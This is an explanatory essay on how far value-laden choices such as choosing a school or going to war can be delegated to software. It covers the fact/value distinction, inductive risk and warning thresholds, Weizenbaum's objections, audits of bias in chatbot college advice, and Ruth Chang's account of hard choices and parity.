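# Delegating value-laden choices to software, from choosing a school to going to war

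## Factual questions, evaluative questions and what it means to delegate a choice

People ask software two kinds of questions. Factual questions are about what is, was or will be true, and evidence can in principle settle them. Evaluative questions are about what is good, fair or worth its drawbacks, and what ought to happen. Many decisions involve both. A value-laden choice requires answering at least one evaluative question, openly or by default. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about how much of such a choice people should delegate to a machine.

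"Which school should I choose?" and "Should we intervene?" are both value-laden questions, though the first concerns one family and a yes to the second could start a war. Both can be divided into the same four parts.

| | Which school should I choose? | Should we intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | How long will the journey take? How would this child's exam results differ between the schools? | How many civilians will die if outside states stay out, and how many if they go in? |
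| Weights | How much do results count against a short journey? | How much do the lives of a state's own soldiers count against the lives of foreign civilians? |
| A rule for acting | Take the highest total, or rule out any school more than an hour away? | Take the best expected outcome, or never go in without a high chance of success? |
| Who may decide | The parent, the child or the school authority? | The head of government, parliament or an international body? |

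The predictions are factual, while the weights and the rule are evaluative. The last row involves both kinds of question. The law may specify who decides, which anyone can look up, but whether that is the right person is an evaluative question.

A weight is a number stating how much one consideration counts relative to another. Suppose a parent scores two schools out of ten. School A gets 8 for exam results and 4 for the journey, and School B gets 5 and 9. If *w* is the weight on results and 1 − *w* the weight on the journey, A's total is 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 4 + 4*w*, and B's is 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 4*w*. The totals are equal when *w* = 0.625. A scores higher above that value, and B scores higher below it. Better data about the schools might change the 8 to a 7, but it can't determine *w*. A questionnaire could reveal which *w* the parent already has in mind, which is a fact about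 the parent, but not whether that weight is sensible. Weighting may not work at all for some choices, because neither option is better and yet the two are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang has a proposal for such cases.

Peter Levine, in *can AI solve "wicked problems"?*, divides the problems of public policy in a similar way. He starts from a 1973 article in which Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems "wicked" if they have no definitive formulation and no point at which anyone can declare them solved. Levine finds three sources of the difficulty. Knowledge about something as complex as a school system is hard to get. The debate is about what should happen, which forecasts of what would happen don't cover. And somebody needs the standing to decide. He leaves open whether a large language model, a program that produces text after training on enormous amounts of it, could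 help with the first by modelling a wide range of society. When he put the question to ChatGPT, it replied that AI can optimise for values but "cannot choose them in a legitimate way". The reply is weak evidence for that claim, since Levine attributes such refusals to what developers have so far told their models to do.

### Is and ought

The classic source for the split between factual and evaluative questions is David Hume, in Book III, Part I of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morality moved without warning from statements joined by "is" to statements joined by "ought", and he asked them to explain how an "ought" could follow from an "is". He wrote that however closely you examine a wilful murder, you will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice, until you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval.

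Philosophers have since condensed this into "Hume's Law". *Thick Ethical Concepts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which any non-trivial valid argument for an evaluative conclusion must have evaluative content in its premises, even if unstated. Much software advice leaves such a premise out. For example, "School A has better results, so you should choose A" needs the further premise that results matter most.

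Hume's law does not depend on his psychology. He also held that morality moves people to act, that reason alone never does, and that morality therefore cannot be a conclusion of reason. One can reject all of that and keep the law. Nor does the law show that evaluative questions lack correct answers, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, the gap between "is" and "ought" may exist even if values are a special kind of fact. If evaluative questions do have correct answers, perhaps a computer could work them out by following a rule. Levine considers the obvious candidate, a rule to maximise total welfare. He objects that nobody has settled which rule is right, and he doubts that good moral reasoning follows a rule of that kind at all. Whether moral truths would turn value questions into technical ones is contested in the 2026 dispute over giving authority to superhuman AI.

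Hume did allow that reason can guide conduct in two ways, by revealing that something people would care about exists and by finding the means to it. Forecasting software can do both. A mother who learns from a chatbot that the further school has a pool may suddenly want a place there for her daughter. The chatbot supplied the fact, which matters to the mother because her daughter loves swimming.

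### Words that describe and judge at once

Many ordinary words, such as "cruel", "selfish", "courageous" and "tactful", both describe and evaluate. In 1985, Bernard Williams called the concepts they express "thick", and described their use as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". An act is selfish only if the person puts himself ahead of others in some way, and that is often a reason not to do it. "Wrong" and "good" are thin concepts, which evaluate but describe very little.

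In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Hilary Putnam's (2002) favourite example of a word that both describes and evaluates is "cruel". Someone who calls a child's teacher very cruel has criticised him as a teacher and as a man, without needing to add that he isn't a good one. But a historian can also use the word descriptively, to report that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions. Defenders of a sharp split between fact and value usually answer that such words combine a neutral description with an attitude. Putnam replies, in a passage that the Mises Review quotes, that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using "cruel" or a synonym. John McDowell had similarly argued that an outsider who did not grasp the evaluative point of a virtue word could not predict which new cases insiders would apply it to.

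Philippa Foot tried to derive an evaluation from facts alone. If an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect, she argued, it would be inconsistent to deny that it is rude, and "rude" condemns. The common reply makes a parallel argument with "lewd", a word many people dislike: an act is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a way. Plenty of people accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves, and if they can do so with "lewd", others can do so with "rude". The dispute remains open, because Foot's defenders can answer that refusing to say "lewd" might be like refusing to call a dried plum a prune, which makes it no less a prune.

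Much of the distinction survives for practical purposes, though, and Putnam agrees. Following John Dewey, he attacks a dichotomy, the idea that every meaningful statement must fall on one side or the other. An ordinary distinction works within a range and can be expected to fail in some cases. The weight *w* is well inside that range. As a rough test, if two people could agree on every prediction and still disagree about what to do, their remaining disagreement is evaluative.

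Thick words call for some care with the top row of the table. Somebody had to judge which entries belonged in a column headed "failing schools" or "aggressive acts", even though the column looks like data. Putnam adds that even physicists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories. He is right, but those values concern how to describe the world, and a parent can't use them to decide how far an eleven-year-old should travel. He also insists that people can reason about values well or badly, so calling a question evaluative doesn't mean that any answer will do.

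### Agreement and checking are separate matters

People confuse the distinction between factual and evaluative questions with two others, which are whether people agree on the answer and whether anyone can check it.

Whether a question is factual or evaluative does not depend on how hard it is to answer or how much people disagree about it. The claim that a school should not let its staff beat pupils is evaluative, but few parents would dispute it, and there is little need to consult the public before a program screens out schools on that ground. Whether smaller classes raise exam results is a factual question on which informed people have long disagreed. Whether a particular child would have been happier at another school is also factual, but no one will ever observe the answer, because the child went to only one of them. The same is true of how many people would have died had an army stayed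 at home. Rittel and Webber's list of what makes problems wicked includes several obstacles to answering factual questions like these: no way to test the chosen solution, no ethical way to experiment, and no earlier case quite like the present one.

Some questions about values become checkable once somebody has settled the value. A school board makes an evaluative choice when it rules that no child under eleven may travel more than 45 minutes, but whether a plan complies is then a factual question that anyone with a timetable can test.

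People who confuse these distinctions sometimes treat every uncheckable question as "a matter of values". They then give up on forecasts that could be better, and leave everyone free to believe whatever suits them. Others treat an agreed value as a fact, and may apply it where people no longer agree. The question of who decides is most pressing for contested values, on which informed and reasonable people disagree.

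### How values get into technical work

An engineer who builds a system to rank schools or warn of attacks has to specify the evaluative parts too. One way is to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really value. Exam results are an imperfect proxy for a good education because they partly reflect which children a school admits. A count of the dead, used as a proxy for the harm of a war, leaves out everyone who fled. Levine thinks that people who judge a school well judge it as a whole, not as a set of separate variables. If he is right, even a good collection of proxies would miss something.

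A value judgement can also enter through the objective function, the quantity that a program is instructed to maximise or minimise. Suppose there are two bus plans for three children. Under one, the journeys last 10, 10 and 70 minutes, and under the other all three last 35. A program that minimises total travel time picks the first plan, with 90 minutes against 105. A program that minimises the longest journey picks the second. Both programs use the same data and work correctly. Choosing between them means deciding whether two short journeys justify one child's very long one, and whoever wrote the objective made that decision, perhaps without realising it.

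The least obvious way values enter a factual question is through a judgment about which error is worse. Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make this judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they must decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand far more confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner noted that statisticians commonly tested at levels of 5 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.3 per cent, and quoted a textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about these. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain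 reaction would follow, and whether they had ever put the problem to themselves in that form.

Philosophers now call this inductive risk. *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, ranks it among the strongest challenges to the ideal of value-free science. The overview draws on Rudner and Heather Douglas for the central claim that, because scientific inferences can be wrong, the practical consequences of error should influence how much evidence people require.

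The probability at which a system should warn of an attack depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is coming, *M* the harm from missing a real attack and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Warning is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad, say because it could set off a war, it is 0.9. A forecast of 30 per cent therefore triggers a warning only in the first case, even though the sensors and the model are the same in all three.

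Rudner anticipated the objection that a scientist could report only the probability of a hypothesis and let others decide whether it is high enough. He answered that reporting a probability of *p* already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey (1956) rejected this answer and argued that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgments, then accepting them is not the scientist's job. Isaac Levi later objected that only decisions about how to act need values of this kind, and that a scientist can decide what to believe without them.

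Rudner's answer to the objection seems weaker than the rest of his paper. Settling on "30 per cent" does take some judgment about what is good enough, but that judgment depends much less on how bad a war would be. For software, Jeffrey's position is most useful as a design option. A system that displays 30 per cent leaves the person reading it to set *F* and *M*, while a system that shows either a red light or nothing has a ratio between them built in. Levi's response is less helpful because people who buy warning systems intend to act on them. Where a threshold has to be built in, Rudner gives sound advice that objectivity requires being precise about which value judgments one is making and which others one might have made.

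### What Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was startled by how quickly people confided in it. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, centers on the difference between deciding and choosing. According to the SSRC's summary, deciding is a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, while choosing is the product of judgment, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. In the school example, somebody chooses the weights and the rule, and picking A or B is then a matter of deciding.

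Joseph Weizenbaum objected to giving computers certain decisions on moral grounds, not because he expected them to get the answers wrong. In a passage quoted in David Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even reach "correct" ones in some cases, but always on bases that "no human being should be willing to accept". He wrote that the limits on their use are a matter of what ought to be done, and that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, gives his examples as law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning. It adds another reason, that large AI programs are incomprehensible. Someone may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov.

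Bruce Buchanan wrote in a 1976 review of the book (reposted by Fujita, 2023) that Weizenbaum also wanted researchers to avoid tools that substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". Buchanan conceded that managers and physicians had handed some of their responsibility to technology, but thought that competent ones would learn a tool's limits before using it. Weizenbaum (1976) replied to John McCarthy, a harsher critic, that McCarthy had missed the main point, which was that no single perspective, whether that of the computer, science, religion or a political dogma, is enough to understand the world.

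Weizenbaum makes two separate arguments. The argument from wisdom, which he qualifies with the word "now", depends on what machines are like, so a sufficiently capable machine might overturn it. He applied the argument about acceptable bases for a decision even to decisions that come out right, so a better model does not answer it. Its weakness is that he applied it to whole tasks. A law case involves counting dates and finding precedents as well as passing sentence, and a ban on delegating the sentence is no reason to do the other two by hand.

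### Informing, recommending and making the choice

Delegation comes in degrees. Software informs a choice when it supplies journey times or casualty estimates and a person weighs them. It recommends when it ranks the options or names one, which requires weights and a rule from some source, even though a person still has the final say. It makes the choice when its output takes effect without anyone approving the individual case. Engineers call the first two kinds of software decision-support systems.

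There is no sharp line between the degrees of delegation. Choosing ten facts to list about a school also means deciding what to leave out. If officials never reject a program's recommendations, the program is in effect making the decisions. This can easily happen because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Levine worries that people may gradually come to accept a machine's answers to wicked problems because their own are not clearly better and the machine's are instant and cheap. They would then lose the role of deciding, which he thinks is valuable in itself.

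The bottom row of the table needs two more terms. Legitimacy is the right of a person or body to make a decision for others, whether or not the decision is correct. A parent has the right to choose her son's school and a stranger does not, even if the stranger would choose a better one. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must give reasons for a decision, and that others can overrule, sanction or remove them for it.

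In a 1972 passage that Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum warned that software could weaken accountability, because people have no basis for challenging "what the machine says" if no human is responsible for it. Australians later had to work out what accountable delegation requires after Robodebt, an automated debt scheme, went wrong.

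## A student asks a chatbot which school to choose

Many American teenagers now consult AI about where to study. *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026), a survey of 5,095 high-school students by the education consulting company EAB, found that 46 per cent had used AI to gather information about colleges by late 2025, up from 26 per cent that spring. Of those who used AI in their search, 62 per cent had tried to find colleges that would suit them, 48 per cent had looked for colleges they didn't already know, and 48 per cent had researched application requirements.

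Some students changed their lists because of AI answers. About a third discovered a college they hadn't considered, 34 per cent became more interested in one, and 18 per cent dropped one. These are presumably shares of the AI users, since 56 per cent said that AI had made their search easier, but only 46 per cent of all students had used it. If so, about 8 per cent of all students dropped a college because of an AI answer.

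Parents also use AI to research colleges. EAB's *More than Half of Parents Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026) reports a survey of 2,515 parents of high-school students, conducted in April and May 2026. It found that 57 per cent had used AI to evaluate or compare colleges, and 34 per cent said it had helped them discover new ones. *AI Gains Ground as a College-Search Tool for Parents* (Walsh, 2026), which covers the same survey, reports that about a third turn to AI to gather and sift information, so the 57 per cent may include many who only tried it. Only 11 per cent named AI tools among the most helpful sources, while 53 per cent named colleges' in-person events.

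EAB has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells recruitment and marketing services to colleges, including help with becoming more visible in AI answers. In its student report, it urges colleges to treat AI as an audience. The student sample was also 72 per cent female. Still, even if the true share were half of 46 per cent, it would include many teenagers.

The students differed in how much of the decision they handed over. Some asked only for application deadlines. One told the chatbot their priorities, which were to stay in state, spend little, put their studies first and live at home, and it agreed that a particular college was the right fit. Another asked which colleges to apply to "based on what you know about me", which left the chatbot to guess the student's priorities.

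### Two schools and two sets of weights

Suppose a student is choosing between two schools and scores each out of ten for exam results, travel and arts.

| | Results | Travel | Arts | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School North | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| School South | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With the first set of weights, North's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.2, and South's is 6.8. With the second set, North drops to 6.3 and South rises to 7.2, though no fact about either school has changed. If travel and arts always share the remaining weight equally, the schools tie when results get a weight of about 0.54. North wins if results get more weight than that, and South wins if they get less.

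A parent and a child may well value different things in a college. When EAB asked parents what makes a college worth its cost, their four most common answers all concerned work: internships and other active learning, job placement, career prospects and earning potential. One of the students had asked ChatGPT to read comments from people enrolled at a college and "describe the vibe". A chatbot could give both parent and child good advice while recommending a different school to each.

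Facts can also change which school ranks first. With the first set of weights, North leads by only 0.4, so its lead would disappear if better data lowered its results score from 9 to about 8.3.

The scores are also partly value judgments. A timetable can show that the journey to North takes 50 minutes, but somebody has to decide that 50 minutes deserves a 4. A teenager who likes reading on the bus might give it a 7, which would bring North level with South at 7.2 under the second set of weights. A family might also refuse any school that scores below 5 for travel, in which case a 4 would rule out North however good its results are.

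A chatbot therefore needs several kinds of input, and it can find only some of them without the student's help.

| Input | Where a chatbot can get it |
|---|---|
| Past results, fees and entry requirements | Published sources, which may be out of date |
| Journey time | A timetable, once the student gives an address |
| How this student would do at each school | A prediction based on similar students, which nobody can fully check |
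| How much the student enjoys music or minds a long bus ride | The student |
| The scales, the weights and any fixed limits | The student and family, or else the chatbot's own assumptions |

The last row causes most of the difficulty. Even if a chatbot never multiplies a score by a weight, putting North first in effect treats results as more important than travel and arts together. A student who sees only the ranking can't tell how much more important, or whether a small change would have reversed the ranking.

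Chatbots often ask for some of the information they need. Michael Petrilli, president of the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, had interns ask ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok "Should I go to college?" for his Education Next article *Hey, Claude, Should I Go To College?* All four said it depends and suggested questions for the student to consider. Petrilli found this reasonable, but complained that none asked for test scores or discussed the 40 per cent of students who leave college without a degree or credential. On the figures he cites, a student with a grade average of 3.5 needs about 1250 on the SAT, a US admissions test, to have an even chance of finishing.

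He is right that students should hear those odds, but the odds alone can't establish his claim that college is "most certainly a bad idea" for someone with low grades and scores. As with the attack warning, the threshold depends on how the two outcomes compare. A 30 per cent chance of finishing is good enough for a student who values a degree three times as much as they fear dropping out, but not for one who gives the two equal weight. Researchers can estimate the money at stake, but it is up to the student to say how much they mind the risk.

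### Audits of educational advice

Researchers have tested chatbots' educational advice by asking the same questions about many invented students, or on behalf of many invented users. When an answer looks bad, it may contain a factual error, treat similar students unequally, or rest on an unstated judgment about how much each consideration should count. Identifying the problem matters because better data won't settle that judgment.

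*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of unequal treatment. The researchers wrote 900 short descriptions of students, covering ten situations such as college counselling and course placement. Some contained almost no information, and others gave grades and attendance. Each description came in 15 versions that were identical except for a label, such as "low-income", "affluent" or just "a student". Six models, told to act as experienced school counsellors, answered three multiple-choice questions about every version, for a total of 243,000 responses.

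When the models were given only the label, their college-counselling answers for low-income students averaged 0.42 points below those for "a student", on a scale from 1 to 4. Answers for affluent students averaged 0.47 points above, a gap of almost a full point between the two groups. On one of the questions, the scale ran from going straight to work to attending a good university. Across all the groups, the average difference from "a student", in either direction, fell from 0.19 with vague descriptions to 0.07 with concrete ones.

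Of the models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with a statistically significant difference for only one of the 14 labelled groups. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast separated rich and poor students the most. DeepSeek Reasoner stayed biased even when given average grades and attendance.

Only the label changed, so this is unequal treatment. It is harder to judge whether the answers were also factually wrong, because the students were invented and have no real outcomes to check the answers against. A model might be right that low-income students reach university less often on average, but a counsellor who advises a particular student on the basis of that average may help to keep it low. One good reason for advice to vary with income is that a poorer student may care more about fees. But concern about fees has no bearing on academic potential, which was the subject of one of the three college-counselling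 questions.

The test was also artificial, because the models had to reply with a single letter, whereas in a real conversation they could have asked for the student's grades. And the bias isn't always against poorer students. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), models acting as admissions officers favoured applicants who were the first in their family to attend college or who qualified for a fee waiver.

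Chatbots seem to give AI an unstated weight when recommending what to study. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for the top five fields, skills, topics, specialisations or subjects to study, in 25 different wordings. AI appeared in 98.55 per cent of the lists and was nearly always first. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias, because there is no authoritative list showing how often AI should appear. They also warn that all their questions asked for the current "top", "best" or "most promising" options, and that this wording makes models more likely to recommend AI.

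Those questions included nothing about who was asking or what they cared about. The "top" subject could be the best paid, the fastest growing or the most interesting, so the models had to pick a meaning. A student who asks such a vague question bears some responsibility for the answer, but a chatbot could still state which meaning it used.

The same study did find factual errors. The models estimated salaries for about 2,000 US jobs listed in official visa application records, half in AI and half in similar jobs outside it. They overestimated pay by 11.0 per cent for the AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for the others. In a second test, which changed only the job title, an AI title raised the estimate by about 10 per cent, although actual pay for the paired jobs differed by less than 3 per cent. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes award, by about 28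 per cent more than they did for comparable computing programmes.

All 11 models erred in the same direction on both tasks. None could search the web, so a chatbot that looks up salaries may do better. Until chatbots do, a student who reasonably cares a lot about pay will base the choice partly on an inflated salary figure.

If a chatbot gives the same answer to users with different priorities, those priorities probably don't affect the answer much. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 questions on ten topics to Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. They wrote the questions to suit nine types of user, including people on a budget and people who want the highest quality. Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and institutions across user types. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was more balanced but not neutral. The researchers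 warn that such preferences could draw students towards regions that already dominate.

The chatbot would produce this result if it gave heavy weight to how well known a school is in America. The cause might also be something less like a judgement, such as training text that mentions American names far more often than others. Either way, the user gets biased advice. Marketing could add further bias, since colleges can now pay companies such as EAB to make them more prominent in AI answers, and a student can't easily tell which colleges have done so.

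An older audit has more dramatic numbers but is weak evidence about current chatbots. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The researchers combined three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities into 360 profiles, and asked for master's programmes where the applicant would have a good chance of acceptance. Between 52 and 80 per cent of the suggestions were in the United States or the United Kingdom. On a prestige score from 0 to 1, Mistral's suggestions averaged 0.96 for "high-class" applicants and 0.57 for "low-class" ones. The researchers caution that larger or closed models may behave differently.

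The models suggested social-policy courses to many women and transgender applicants even when the prompt described a strong engineering background, which is plainly unequal treatment. The tilt towards Britain and America may partly reflect limited information about other countries, since Gemma named universities in only about 17 per cent of countries. The drop in prestige for poorer applicants may reflect prejudice against them or an assumption that they needed somewhere cheaper. A good adviser would have asked about their budget.

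The audit's scoring also depends on value judgements. Its score for how well a suggestion fits a student gives equal weight to prestige, subject match and accessibility. Accessibility falls with the distance between the capitals of the student's country and the university's, and it falls ten times as fast for "low-class" students as for "high-class" ones. At 2,000 kilometres, accessibility is 0.82 for a rich student and 0.14 for a poor one. So a model scores higher if it keeps poorer students close to home, yet the researchers criticise models for offering those students less prestigious universities. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict, and equal weighting is only one way to balance them.

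### The case for asking a chatbot

Many students who consult a chatbot have no good adviser. In *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?*, Prothero (2026) points out that some US students have no access to a good school counsellor, and that even good counsellors may be responsible for hundreds of students. Madeleine Rhyneer of EAB told her that AI gives such students information they might otherwise have missed. Rhyneer also worried about teenagers who put a chatbot's advice above that of their families, teachers or counsellors.

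Human advisers have biases too. Adamczyk and colleagues cite research in which teachers expected less of poorer pupils than of richer ones with equal achievement. The study didn't put its vignettes to human counsellors, so it can't show whether a student would get fairer advice from a person. A well-chosen model given the student's actual grades might advise better than some human counsellors.

The argument that chatbots widen students' options is strongest when a chatbot adds colleges to a list. If it suggests three unfamiliar colleges for odd reasons, the student loses an hour looking them up but may find one they love. Removing a college is riskier because the student may never look at it again, and so never discover that the reason for removing it was wrong. It is therefore more worrying that 18 per cent of students dropped a college than that a third found a new one.

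Using a chatbot for help with procedures is safer still, because the student has already made the value-laden choice. *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road* reports a field experiment at Georgia State University in which a virtual assistant helped students who had committed to the university complete the steps before enrolment. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to enrol on time.

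A counsellor could check an AI-made list for mistakes and strange priorities, but often doesn't get the chance. When a member of EAB's staff told a group of counsellors that 46 per cent of college-bound students were using AI in their search, most said this didn't match what they saw. They weren't seeing students' conversations with AI, and students mostly weren't asking them to look over the lists.

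Researchers testing whether AI advice improves real college applications have to decide what counts as an improvement. Chen, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Simulated College Admissions with AI Advice on Understanding*, plan to study 900 Chinese students who have their exam scores but haven't yet applied. Some will receive only information about the admissions system, some will also practise in a simulation, and some will practise with AI advice. The main measure of success is admission to a more selective college. That makes sense if, as the researchers suspect, students aim too low because they misunderstand the rules. But a student who understands the rules and picks a less selective college to stay near a sick parent would count as a worse result.

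A Danish trial uses a broader set of measures. Kohler (2026), in *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?*, plans to assign about 2,000 potential applicants to either a chatbot or the national information website. The trial will track whether they change their rankings, how confident and stressed they feel, how well they judge their chances of admission, and whether they later drop out. Judging those chances more accurately is an improvement on almost anyone's values, but a changed ranking could be for better or worse. Neither trial has reported results.

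Some chatbots are designed to favour one answer. The chatbot in *Correcting Asymmetry of Information* is meant to correct mistaken beliefs about the costs and benefits of higher education, and also to make students more likely to intend to enrol. Correcting a mistake that puts a student off serves both aims, but the aims conflict when a student has overestimated what a degree would do for them.

A Greek trial, *AI Recommendations for Centralized University Applications* (2026), bases its suggestions on each student's interests, preferred locations and stated priorities. That is a better starting point, though people don't always know their priorities before they see their options. A chatbot could help by showing where its recommendation would change. For the two schools above, it could say that it would recommend North if results count for more than about 54 per cent of the decision, and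 South if they count for less. The student may find it much easier to decide which side of that line they are on than to supply three weights.

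## Ruth Chang's proposal for choices that have no best option

A student may be unable to say whether exam results count for more than 54 per cent of the decision, even after visiting both schools and talking it over for weeks. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks such a student may not be missing anything. She thinks some choices have no best option, even though the options aren't equally good. She calls these hard choices, and thinks people face them all the time, for example between law and philosophy or between the city and the country. When a machine chooses on our behalf, she wants it to recognise hard choices and return them to a person.

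### Why not keep machines as aids?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes machine help with both personal and public decisions, such as whether to marry or go to war. She imagines a career app that tells users what share of people with similar psychological profiles succeeded as lawyers and what share as graphic designers. The user weighs the figures and decides. Some technologists would allow this kind of help but ban machines from making the choice itself, partly because systems that learn from human behaviour reproduce human prejudice.

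Chang argues against the ban because she doubts that any government or organisation could enforce it, least of all worldwide. She also points out that algorithms already decide what news people read and whether they qualify for a mortgage. She expects such machines to spread anyway, so she would rather work on making them safe and useful.

Both reasons concern feasibility, so they don't show that a ban would be wrong where someone could enforce it. A hospital can forbid its own software to allocate beds even if the rest of the world allows it. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021), Chang wrote that if AI can't respect human values, the next best thing is to use it as an enhanced calculator that makes none of our decisions. A lot depends on her design proposal because this earlier fallback closely resembles the rule she now thinks nobody can enforce.

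### The small-improvement argument

Standard decision theory assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that people who assume this treat values like lengths. If neither of two planks is longer, they must be the same length. She sees no reason to expect values to work this way, since they differ in quality as well as quantity.

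Her main evidence is the small-improvement argument. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies it to someone choosing between music and accountancy, who cares only about artistic pleasure and financial security. Spelled out, the steps are:

1. Music is neither better nor worse than accountancy as a career for this person.
2. Accountancy with an extra $500 a year is better than accountancy without it.
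3. Accountancy with the extra $500 is still not better than music.
4. If music and accountancy had been equally good, the $500 would have put accountancy ahead. It didn't, so they were not equally good.
5. Music is therefore neither better than, worse than nor equal to accountancy.

A weighted total can't produce this pattern. If two schools tie exactly, a slightly shorter bus ride to one of them puts it ahead.

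The standard of comparison has to stay the same throughout. If step 1 were about careers as a whole and step 2 only about money, the conclusion would not follow. The improvement must also be big enough to notice, so anyone who thinks $500 is trivial can imagine a larger sum.

The argument eliminates only three relations, so it might still be that the two careers can't be compared. Chang rejects this possibility, mainly because people sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one career over another, and she can't see how they could if the careers couldn't be compared. She also distinguishes comparing from measuring. Options can lack a common unit, which she calls incommensurability, and still be easy to choose between. For example, no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being.

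Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". Two options are on a par if they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of overall value. A bowl of lemon sorbet may be on a par with a slice of apple pie, whereas a thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice. Parity differs from equality in that two options can both be on a par with a third even when one of them is better than the other. For example, a career in music can be on a par with both an ordinary accountancy job and a better-paid one, even though the better-paid job is better than the ordinary one.

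Chang's case against incomparability seems weaker than the small-improvement argument because it assumes that people can settle hard choices by reason. She considers this assumption fairly uncontroversial, but Jean-Paul Sartre would have denied it. He described a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and on Chang's reading he thought that no reasons favoured either course before the student chose.

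### When a coin flip will do

Several other things can make a choice difficult, and Chang thinks a coin flip is acceptable in all of them.

| Source of the difficulty | Example | Why a coin flip is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Two identical job offers | Neither has any advantage |
| Uncertainty | Two firms about which the applicant can learn nothing | It is like choosing between two closed boxes |
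| Incomparability | Options with no basis for comparison, if any exist | Reason gives no guidance, so any selection will do |
| Vagueness | Which of two jobs is more "creative", when the word has blurred edges | The applicant may sharpen the word either way |
| Parity | Music or accountancy | Chang thinks it is not acceptable |

Chang judges whether a coin flip is acceptable only by how the options compare, setting aside outside considerations such as a lack of time.

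Chang says a person can commit to an option instead of flipping a coin. She distinguishes given reasons, which come from the world, such as a salary, from reasons that we create by an act of will. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, someone can commit to a feature of one of them, such as the artistic pleasure of music. Her commitment makes that pleasure a further reason for her, and she may then have most reason to become a musician. Someone else with the same options might commit to financial security and have most reason to become an accountant. By committing, each partly decides who to be. The given reasons limit what a commitment can justify, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. Unlike a promise, a commitment can end as soon as the person no longer stands behind it.

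*An internalist approach to hard choices* (2024) gives a more modest account of the same step. In this account, a choice is hard when a person has several desires and accepts more than one way of adding them up. She settles it by moderating the strength of those desires, which doesn't require a power to create reasons. On both accounts she changes something about herself, which a coin can't do for her.

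Chang's position on coins is hard to reconcile with her view of "drifting". In *Hard Choices*, she allows that people may drift into an option, because it is safest or will please their parents, without putting themselves behind it. She regrets drifting but calls it rational. It is not obvious why drifting into accountancy is rational and flipping a coin for it is not, since the person commits to nothing either way. *Hard choices and ultimate ends* (2024) takes a middle position, in which "plumping" for an option is impermissible in a hard choice but "picking" one is legitimate. Chang uses both words for arbitrary selections, but on her account only someone who picks is still acting as a rational agent. A coin flip seems fine for choosing a holiday, but much less so for the choice facing Sartre's student.

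### What the machine would have to do

Chang described her design in an interview with the podcaster Ben Yeoh, published as Yeoh's *Ruth Chang* (2024). Suppose a hospital asks an algorithm whether to spend money on premature babies or on people with diabetes. Present systems, she says, can answer only that spending on the babies is better, worse or equally good. A redesigned system could also answer that the options are on a par. It would then stop and alert the hospital, and a committee would review the information and commit to one option. The system would then adjust its algorithm by the smallest amount needed to rank the committee's choice as better.

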